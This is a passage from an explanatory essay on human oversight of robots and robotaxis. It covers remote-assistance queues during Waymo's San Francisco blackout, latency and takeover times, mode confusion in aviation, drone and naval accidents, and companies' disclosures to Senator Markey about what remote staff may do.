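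Operators also differ in how much they intervene. In a mug-hanging task in *I3L* (2026), one operator was in control for 34.6 percent of the first round and two others for about 16 percent each. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9, 11.8 and 14.7 percent. A fleet that learned mainly from the first operator would have learned from someone who intervened much more than the others.

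Suppose the delivery company trained its fleet on the kerb operator's mark, as an example of a flat dark object that robots can drive over. Months later, a robot in another city might climb over something similar without asking and hurt someone. The log would show no handoff and no operator. Her click would be one of the causes, but she could not have known what the robots would learn from it. The people who chose to train on unreviewed corrections knew much more and had much more control. Adding corrections can also make the robot's threshold for asking out of date, because, as Liu and colleagues show, it changes both the robot's actions and its uncertainty scores. They therefore recalibrate the threshold after every update.

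A fleet can avoid learning operators' mistakes by learning from outcomes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that improve by sharing records of what worked, without further corrections. Human demonstrations may still have shaped their initial policy, however.

### Waiting for an answer

The methods above decide when to ask, and most of them treat the answer as immediate, but in a real fleet requests queue. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If we assume a request takes an agent 20 seconds, the 70 agents can handle 210 requests a minute, so each vehicle can ask about once every 14 minutes.

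The company would have to stay well below that limit. Requests arrive unevenly, and if the agents were busy every second, the backlog from a surge in requests would never clear. The 70 also include staff who deal with collisions and emergency services. If each vehicle asked once every 20 minutes, requests would use about 71 percent of capacity, which leaves some slack.

The calculation assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. Suppose a power cut affects 800 of the 3,000 vehicles, and each of those needs confirmation at a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving. The other 2,200 still use 110 of the 210 answers available each minute, which leaves 100 for the 800. Each affected vehicle then gets an answer once every eight minutes, so it drives for two minutes and waits for six. If the unfamiliar scenes also doubled the time per request to 40 seconds, capacity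 would fall to 105 answers a minute, less than the 110 that the unaffected vehicles need.

If each request takes 20 seconds, the company would need 170 agents to avoid the wait, and 100 of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Having the vehicles send fewer requests is cheaper, but the company then has to know which requests were unnecessary.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, affecting 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes they ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait until they get it. Waymo said this caused no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m.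 the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. Some vehicles stood at dark intersections until an agent responded. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases in which stopped Waymo vehicles hindered the fire department. At about 2:20 p.m., one blocked traffic near a burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get through. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another vehicle blocked a crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

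Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. Both the vehicles and the people trying to get them out of the way were waiting for Waymo's staff.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, nearly two for each vehicle in the area. More than 96 percent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the total does not measure its effect on traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, of a later city hearing says that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous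 Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these figures are too low because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had explained itself, Smith considered three possible reasons the remote agents didn't catch up: the wireless links had failed, the vehicles were rejecting the advice they received, or the company managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account points to a backlog. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the third vehicle in a line achieves nothing if the first is still waiting, so a queue that treats each vehicle separately can waste answers. In his view, a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE International's scale rather than level 4.

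Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the vehicles' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Published accounts support his main point, since the harm came from late answers and none attributes it to what an individual agent answered. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and it had seen them work in smaller outages. It therefore knew that outages produced requests and how many vehicles it had added since. It had also had a warning about its hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, 38 minutes in total, without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

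Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. It apologised at the hearing on 2 March 2026. Its representatives would not say how long the disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic or give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although a Waymo blog post two weeks earlier implied about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had withheld the number of stops, which it disclosed three weeks later. Without the times and places of the stops, the city cannot work out which delays a faster answer would have prevented.

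### What the remote person sees

When an agent opens the request, she sees the scene through cameras, with a slight delay. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and her seeing it, or between her command and its effect. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies for their latency figures.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
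| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | none listed |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | none listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | none listed |
| Zoox | none listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not provided | not provided |

No federal standard limits these delays. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent figure for remote assistance. Several companies said that when the connection is too slow, a vehicle often goes to its fallback state, typically by pulling over.

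If a child steps into the road in front of a remotely driven vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second), with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the vehicle covers about 22 metres before it starts to brake. The driver sees the child a quarter of a second late and takes an assumed 1.5 seconds to respond, and her command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. Latency accounts for less than 6 of those metres, and her response for almost 17. Cutting the delay to 150 milliseconds each way would save only about 2 metres, whereas one more second of hesitation would add 11. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 miles per hour, and at that speed the vehicle would travel about 9 metres in the same two seconds.

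If she only gives advice, the vehicle's own software is still monitoring the road and can brake for the child during those two seconds. Often the vehicle is already stopped, so it doesn't move during the delay. But the scene can still change, as it did at the kerb, because a pedestrian walks nearly 3 metres in two seconds. Remote advice is therefore safer than remote driving only if the software keeps checking the advice against current sensor data. The companies all assured Markey that their software does this, but his staff doubt it, because a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

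### How quickly people take over, and how well they watch

The 1.5 seconds in that example may be optimistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers who take over from an automated car, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, averaging 2.72 seconds. With a 2.72-second delay, the vehicle in the example would travel 36 metres before braking. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

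These drivers were sitting in the car, whereas a remote operator has to work out what is happening, what it means and what will happen next from a screen that she may have just opened. Mutzenich (2022), in a doctoral thesis on how long it takes to build this situation awareness, considers it inevitable that remote operators will have less of it than someone in the vehicle. One expert interviewed by Wolf and Diermeyer stressed that teleoperation is profitable only if operators spend the waiting time on other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. This makes the problem worse, because an operator who does that will usually be thinking about something else when a request arrives.

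Robots can complete more tasks when software decides when to call a person than when the person watches continuously. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots, each threading rings onto pegs. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and chose when to step in, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game until the software called them, and the robots completed 9.2. Participants also took over less often with ThriftyDAgger, 7.9 times compared with 10.6. But requests helped only when the software chose them well. An older method called people 22.1 times, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks.

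People monitoring a machine may also intervene when they should leave it alone. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which remote operators saw how likely each vehicle was to need help, a timer for any vehicle that had stopped, and an alert once it had stood for ten seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. People are tempted to act when a vehicle stops without explanation, and the alert showed them that the system had registered the stop.

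Observers can't easily tell when an operator has too much to do. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people guide a robot arm in the next room along a curved path while tapping a rhythm. The robot's share of control was either low (at most 0.2) or high (at least 0.6). Participants' ratings of their workload and of their trust in the robot changed significantly with its share. Their tapping accuracy and pupil movements, which should also reflect mental effort, did not. Ten-second trials may be too short for those measures to show a difference. But if operators' sense of their workload can differ from their actual workload, an employer who relies on asking them how they are coping could assign them the wrong number of robots.

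Evidence about latency has a similar weakness. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator study of delayed video and controls, judged the operators' performance "good enough" but concluded that the field still needs real-world studies of remote operation. Pan and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, whereas control-room operators work whole shifts and may receive the most important request many hours in.

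## Mode confusion: acting on a wrong belief about who is in control

An operator who responds quickly and sees the scene clearly can still do the wrong thing if she is mistaken about which mode the machine is in. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does by itself and what its controls do. Where modes differ in who steers, an operator who is wrong about the mode is also wrong about who is in control. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion, and much of what they know about it comes from aviation.

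Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action means different things in different modes, so they count it as a joint breakdown of person and machine. A word processor user makes a mode error only by typing something, but an automated aircraft can change modes without any input. A pilot can therefore also make a mode error by doing nothing, because she thinks the automation is still doing a task that it has stopped doing.

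In a crash at Bangalore that Sarter and Woods discuss, the pilot put an airliner into a mode called open descent without realising it. In that mode, the engines idle and the automation ignores altitude limits the crew has programmed. The mode could be entered in at least three ways, one of which worked only when the aircraft was close to its target altitude. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently unaware that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier target. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact.

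Sarter and Woods also had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission with planned surprises. During an aborted take-off, thirteen of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they left it connected. Two of the thirteen could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one said he had just followed standard procedure. The sample is small and the cockpits are old, but Barshi, citing work from 2024, concludes that people in aviation still struggle to supervise automation.

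### Two diagrams that drift apart

Suppose a delivery robot has three modes. In self-driving, the policy steers. In remote driving, the operator steers with a joystick. In hold, the robot stands still. A control button switches between self-driving and remote driving, and starts remote driving from hold. A stop button puts the robot in hold from either of the other modes. The operator has learned only this, so the diagram in her head contains only these modes and transitions.

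The robot's own diagram has one more arrow, for a return to self-driving if the joystick stays centred for three seconds during remote driving. A developer added this so that robots would not sit idle when operators forgot to hand back control. Nothing on the screen shows when the robot switches.

| Event | Robot's actual mode | Mode the operator believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the control button | Remote driving | Remote driving |
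| She centres the joystick to let a dog pass | Remote driving | Remote driving |
| Three seconds go by | Self-driving | Remote driving |
| She presses the control button to hand back | Remote driving | Self-driving |
| Three more seconds go by | Self-driving | Self-driving |

After the first three seconds, the robot may start moving while the operator believes it will wait for her joystick. When she tries to hand control back, she unknowingly takes it instead, and nobody is driving. Three seconds later, her belief that the robot is driving becomes correct by accident, and anyone who inspected the robot a minute afterwards would find nothing wrong.

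The system has three modes, and the operator can believe it is in any of them, so there are nine combinations, and the operator is wrong in six. The hidden arrow makes two of those six possible. Pressing the stop button ends either mismatch, because it leads to hold in both diagrams. This is a good reason to give a confused operator a button whose effect doesn't depend on the mode.

Sarter and Woods trace poor mode awareness to faulty mental models and to displays that don't make the automation's behaviour clear. The operator's mental model is at fault if nobody told her about the timer, and the display is at fault if she knew about the timer but couldn't see that it had run out. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists three problems: misidentifying the mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and trouble with prediction. The operator at the kerb had the second problem.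 She knew that the robot was steering itself, but not that her mark had switched off its response to pedestrians.

### Other errors that look similar

A useful test for mode confusion is whether the person's action would have made sense in the mode she believed the machine was in. Centring the joystick to hold the robot in place passes this test. Many remote-control accidents involve actions that fail it, and these accidents need other remedies.

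Remote operators can make errors without being confused about the mode, and these errors need different remedies. In August 2006 a contractor flying a Predator drone on a training mission in Nevada tried to retract the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. He was not mistaken about the mode, and a cover over the switch might have prevented the crash. That November another drone pilot steered off the side of a runway after a fault altered the view from the aircraft's camera. He knew he was steering but misperceived where the aircraft was, so he needed a reliable picture. A remote driver who brakes too late for a child may be right about both the mode and the scene, and a lower speed would help her.

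An investigator may not be able to identify mode confusion from logs. If the joystick was idle, the operator may have thought the policy was driving, not seen the hazard, or been about to react. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know what was on the operator's screen and what she believed, but people's memories of what they believed are not very reliable after an accident.

### Searching for mismatches by computer

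*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a computer can compare the two diagrams before an accident happens. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that height, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and cancelled the altitude limit, because the new mode would stop the climb at 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and the aircraft kept climbing because no limit was in force. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. He was wrong about what had happened to the limit as well as about the mode, because he had armed the limit and the autopilot had cancelled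 it.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its climbing mode and whether the limit was armed. He gave the imagined pilot one variable, for whether she expected the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. His condition was that the pilot should always expect a stop when, and only when, the limit is armed or the autopilot is levelling off. A program tried the possible events in every order to find a sequence that broke this condition. In 0.24 seconds it found one with three steps: arming the limit, nearing the chosen altitude, and selecting a rate of climb.

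Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. When Rushby tried a repair that other researchers had suggested, the program found that holding the current altitude now cancelled the limit without the pilot's knowledge. He undid that part, and the program found that if the pilot pressed the arming button a second time late in the climb, the pilot would believe the limit was cancelled while the aircraft continued to level off. After one more change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

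The program tries every possible sequence, while test pilots in a simulator can try only a few. But the program's pilot is a model that the analyst invented. Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot, and that his method can't detect problems caused by overloaded attention. He also cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's finding that the displays of an autopilot then in use left pilots unable to predict the effects of certain actions. It would be hard to blame a pilot for not knowing something that her instruments did not show.

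Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied the approach to cars. They found 23 transitions where a specification left the system's behaviour ambiguous, and 52 that broke at least one of their rules about what the interface should make clear to the driver. These transitions could confuse drivers, but the counts don't show how many drivers would be confused. The findings still weaken a developer's claim that nobody could have foreseen a particular mismatch, at least where the modes are few enough to write down.

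### Nogales, 25 April 2006

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, but its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. They flew it from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who worked the camera. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft or working the camera. On the flying console, the forward position kept fuel flowing and the middle position shut the engine down. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle, which locked the setting.

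According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot's console would not connect to the aircraft before take-off, and a technician got it working by swapping processor cards between the two consoles. Shortly after 3 a.m., one of the pilot's screens went blank and came back with frozen data. The technician saw on the other console that the pilot's had locked up and advised the pilot to move there. The Border Patrol agent at that console gave up his seat.

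The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the levers before switching control. The pilot did not use it and later said he had been in a "hurry". He checked the ignition and the stability system, then switched control to the second console with its lever still in the middle, which cut off the fuel.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the main display in front of him showed no engine data, because a camera operator does not need any. A lower screen showed several warnings in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought they had lost the satellite link. The pilot concluded that the second console had locked up as well.

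In fact it was working, and he was in control of the aircraft, though he believed nobody was. With a quick diagnosis he should have been able to restart the engine. He and the technician instead shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its programme for a lost connection, which began with a climb to 15,000 feet. Without an engine it could only glide, and it soon sank out of radio range. An instructor arrived, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then nobody could regain contact. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house and injured no one.

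The pilot's first mistake was skipping a step, so a lever was still set for the camera when it began to control the engine. His second was a clear case of mode confusion, because he was wrong about whether his console was in control. The missing engine data contributed to this confusion, which lost him the chance to restart the engine.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, without whom he was not allowed to fly. It listed the repeated lock-ups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as factors. Staff had logged nine lock-ups in three months and treated them as routine, restarting the system each time. The pilot had flown a Predator B for only 27 hours and had completed neither of the training modules on handovers. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, whose console has no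 such lever.

In July 2004, the Coast Guard had lost engine power on a very similar General Atomics aircraft after a switch between operating positions, but the crew restarted the engine. The hazard and its cause were therefore evident almost two years before the crash. The pilot was the last person who could have moved the lever, but the people who kept the design had more time to think about the problem and, after the earlier incident, a reason to do so. The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to require a modification from the manufacturer, so its recommendations covered more than its statement of cause.

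### The USS John S. McCain, 21 August 2017

Eleven years later, ten sailors died because the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* believed that the ship had lost its steering as it overtook the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait. Nobody was operating the ship remotely, but control could pass between several stations, two of them side by side on the bridge and another towards the stern. Operators in a control room who can each take over the same vehicle face a similar difficulty.

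The helmsman controlled both steering and thrust. The captain ordered that a second sailor, at a station called the lee helm, take over thrust. During the transfer, somebody moved steering to the lee helm too. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports, that it is unclear who did this. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate who was helping both said they were transferring thrust.

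The Diplomat (2017) explains that the helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. When steering moved to the other station, the rudder went to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. From then on, several people acted on different false beliefs.

| Person | Belief | Actual situation |
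|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | The ship had lost steering | The steering worked, from the lee helm |
| Helmsman | The emergency button would send steering to the stern | It would have restored the bridge team's control |
| Lee helmsman and boatswain's mate | They were moving only thrust | Steering had moved as well |
| Officer of the deck | The system was already in backup manual mode, so the button was unnecessary | It was in another mode |

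The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman pulled back one throttle, but the software had not linked the two, so only the left propeller slowed. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision*, the right propeller was still turning fast enough for 20 knots, which swung the ship further left towards the tanker. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes an on-screen button that sailors had to check to make sure both shafts would work together. Displays visible from almost anywhere on the bridge showed each propeller's speed, yet no one noticed the mismatch for more than a minute.

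About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors at the stern station took over the steering. Their station was set to a rudder angle almost as far left as the rudders could go, so the turn briefly became sharper. They corrected it too late, and the ships collided at 5.24 a.m., roughly four minutes after the transfer began.

The steering never failed. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces the investigators' conclusion that pressing the emergency button would have given the crew back their steering and probably avoided the collision. The crew had therefore rehearsed, or at least had on paper, a way to regain steering without working out where it had gone. They didn't use it because two people were wrong about what the button did or whether they needed it.

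The ship had been running in backup manual mode, in which any station could take control without another station's agreement. In the computer-assisted modes, two people at different stations had to act to complete a transfer. The captain told investigators that he thought backup manual gave a more direct connection to the steering, and that other captains preferred it too. Longreads' *On Course for Certain Disaster* (2019), summarising a ProPublica investigation, reports that the system had many computer faults, and his choice was reasonable if he was worried about them. But it removed the two-person requirement, which was the one safeguard against this kind of accident.

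NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Contributing factors were the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode. The investigators also found that the touchscreen's design made the errors more likely, and that the lee helmsman in particular was acutely tired. He and the boatswain's mate were on loan from another ship, whose steering controls were "significantly different", according to the Singaporean report described in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Even the officer in charge of training standards for bridge equipment did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

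Longreads recounts that the Navy blamed the captain and the sailors who were steering. The Navy's report also faulted senior officers' training and leadership, but it put much more weight on the people aboard the ship than the NTSB did. The NTSB's order of causes seems better. The captain was responsible for his ship, and he made a poor decision to rearrange the controls in heavy traffic when he could have waited. But the helmsman had been in the Navy for only six months, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to shift steering from one station to another.

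At Nogales, the same agency had listed the pilot's error first among the causes. One difference is that he had a checklist for transferring control and did not use it, whereas the sailors had no adequate written procedure for transferring steering. They did fail to follow their emergency procedure, but only after the steering had moved. This difference justifies only some of the contrast in blame, because nobody had trained the pilot to transfer control on his equipment either.

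### Showing who has control

The most obvious remedy is a display that always shows the current mode and who is in control. Rushby tested this in his model by adding a light that was on whenever the altitude limit was armed. He also made the simulated pilot forgetful, so that she sometimes remembered the setting as the opposite of what it was. As long as she looked at the light before every action, none of her actions surprised her. The light therefore carried enough information, but the model can't show that a tired person would look at it. The light also offers less protection to a pilot who takes no action because she thinks everything is in order.

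The *McCain*'s propeller displays were in plain view, but nobody used them in time. Sarter and Woods point out that operators are often already busy looking at other things, and suggest announcing mode changes by sound or touch. The sound has to be specific. At Nogales, the technician attributed the alarm to the wrong fault because every fault triggered the same sound. The warning must also come early enough. The captain in the NASA simulator turned his wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed modes, too soon for a signal given at the moment of the change to have stopped him. For the delivery robot, a countdown during the three idle seconds would be better than a light that comes on when they end.

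### Matching the controls before a transfer

In both accidents, a station took over with its controls in the wrong position. The Predator's checklist required the pilot to match the levers, and sailors were supposed to match each steering console to the ordered rudder angle, according to The Diplomat. With matched controls, the drone's engine would have kept running and the destroyer's rudder would not have jumped to the left when the stern station took over. The evidence for matching controls before a transfer is stronger than the evidence for most remedies, although it comes from only two cases.

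A rule that people must remember in an emergency is a weak form of the remedy. After the Nogales crash, somebody proposed changing the consoles to block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge how well the change worked, because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer had not released the details. If the first console has frozen, its reported lever positions may be wrong, and the block may stop the pilot from transferring control just when he most needs to. Designers could let him override the block, but then they would have to make sure he knew what he was overriding. Alternatively, the new console could keep the last valid setting until its operator deliberately moves the lever.

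### Saying it aloud

Pilots who share a cockpit commonly pass control with a spoken exchange. One says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first confirms it. This exchange, called positive transfer of control, is meant to ensure that exactly one pilot believes she is flying and that both know who it is. A remote driver who relieves a colleague mid-shift can do the same over a headset.

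The exchange checks two people's beliefs against each other but not against the machine. On the *McCain*, the lee helmsman could have sincerely announced that he had thrust, and the helmsman could have confirmed it, while control of the steering moved as well. The exchange would not have resolved what Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* calls confusion about "who had control of what." A better procedure would name each function separately and end with a small test. The helmsman would say that he still had steering, turn the wheel a degree and watch the rudder respond. At Nogales there was only one pilot, moving between seats, so he had nobody to talk to unless the technician took the second seat, as the agency's procedures required.

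Software can enforce the agreement instead. The *McCain*'s computer-assisted modes required action at both stations, and the teleoperation experts interviewed by Wolf and Diermeyer described a vehicle that has to approve the operator's request before she can drive. Sarter and Woods discuss a broader version, in which every team member, human or machine, must agree to every input, but they think it would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Requiring agreement only when control changes hands would add much less work, but it needs an exception for when a station fails or a person doesn't answer. The Navy's backup manual mode was such an exception, and crews had come to use it as their normal mode.

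### Having fewer modes

Sarter and Woods's first recommendation is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. An operator can be wrong about the current mode in two ways if there are two modes, six if there are three, and 90 if there are ten. Most of these errors may be unreachable or harmless, so the count is only a rough guide to the danger. But it helps explain why the pilots in their study who had less experience of automated cockpits tended to rely on a single mode in many situations, including some it didn't suit.

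Customers want different features, and a mode that wastes fuel in one situation may save it in another, so designers are under pressure to add modes. They can often remove a dangerous transition more easily than a whole mode. If the delivery robot switched to hold after three idle seconds, the operator could still be wrong about its mode, but it would be standing still, as she expected. The developer would have to accept that some robots will be forgotten and left waiting on the pavement.

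## Robotaxis: remote advice and remote driving

Most American self-driving companies have left out remote driving, so their systems have one fewer mode and their remote operators can't be mistaken about whether they are driving. But an operator's advice can still determine what the vehicle does next, so authority may pass to the operator even when control does not.

Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from letters that Senator Edward J. Markey obtained in early 2026. On 3 February he sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by 26 March. Their letters are good evidence of what each company permits but weaker evidence of how well the arrangements work, because policy staff, lawyers and executives wrote them for a critic who was likely to publish them.

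### Who may do what

Aurora took the same position as most of the others. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's remote specialists cannot steer or brake, and that the truck follows a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

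| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle may do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Ignore it if there is no safe way to follow it |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Refuse if, for example, an object is in the path |
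| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decide whether and how to follow it |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths and, in rare cases, move a stopped car at 2 mph | Reject advice |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Refuse to grant direct control |

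"Advice" from May Mobility's staff can include approving a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This approval is rather like the kerb operator's mark, except that May Mobility's software has to validate the choice before acting on it.

Waymo's agents wait in a common pool and take requests as they come, rather than watching particular cars, according to a letter from Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations. Some requests are only to check whether a car is clean or empty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. McNamara also disclosed a recovery tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

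McNamara did not class this as remote driving. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the agent is driving, even at low speed, if the command sets the steering angle directly, and assisting if the car still plans the movement. "Fixed steering angles" sounds more like driving, but McNamara's description is too short to be sure.

Tesla openly permits remote driving. Its operators may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. In Tesla's letter, Karen Steakley, a policy director, described this as a final step after every other intervention has failed, meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla's field staff. She also listed starting "only from a stationary position" among the safety requirements, which is not quite consistent with the 2 mph limit. An operator would need to know which rule the software enforces.

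### What the companies withheld

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Waymo argued that the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software. May Mobility objected that the numbers could mislead because companies measure interventions differently.

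May Mobility has a point, because one company might count every session in which an agent opened the video, and another only the sessions that changed the vehicle's path. But a regulator could solve this by defining what to count. The trade-secret argument is harder to dismiss, since a rival could learn something from the figures. But that is a reason to keep the figures from rivals, and the public has an interest in them too.

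Markey also asked for every crash or near miss to which remote staff had contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the matter as confidential, and Tesla did not respond to the question. Aurora replied that its specialists do not operate the truck, which does not answer the question, because bad advice can also contribute to a crash. Zoox referred him to its public crash reports.

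Five weeks before Waymo's letter of 17 February, one of its agents gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas. There was no crash, so Waymo could argue that the event fell outside Markey's question. Two weeks after the letter, federal investigators described the agent's role.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching in the left eastbound lane. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus showing these signals.

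NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video to describe how a Waymo came to pass a school bus. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove between it and the bus, in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

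At the first step, the ADS had the authority to stop the car and used it correctly. The developers had settled the second step long before that morning, when they decided that the software would ask a person this question and how to word it. The agent had authority only to report a fact about the bus. The agent never told the car to go and, under the division that McNamara described, had no authority over its movement. At the last step, the ADS again had full authority, including the right to disregard the answer, and it drove on.

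Formally, the ADS made every driving decision, but the agent's "No" appears to have ended the wait. If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was until the bus put its signals away. Like many advisers, the agent had more influence than formal authority, which makes it harder to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driving licence or was misled by outdated video, the two possible explanations Markey's staff raised. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it passed, so a video delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them.

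The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant either. An agent who could not see the signals clearly might also have wanted a third option. The passing traffic could have misled the agent too, since four drivers had just behaved as if the bus were not loading. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly even when the picture is unclear. These explanations are conjecture until the NTSB establishes what was on the screen.

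### Refusing advice that the software asked for

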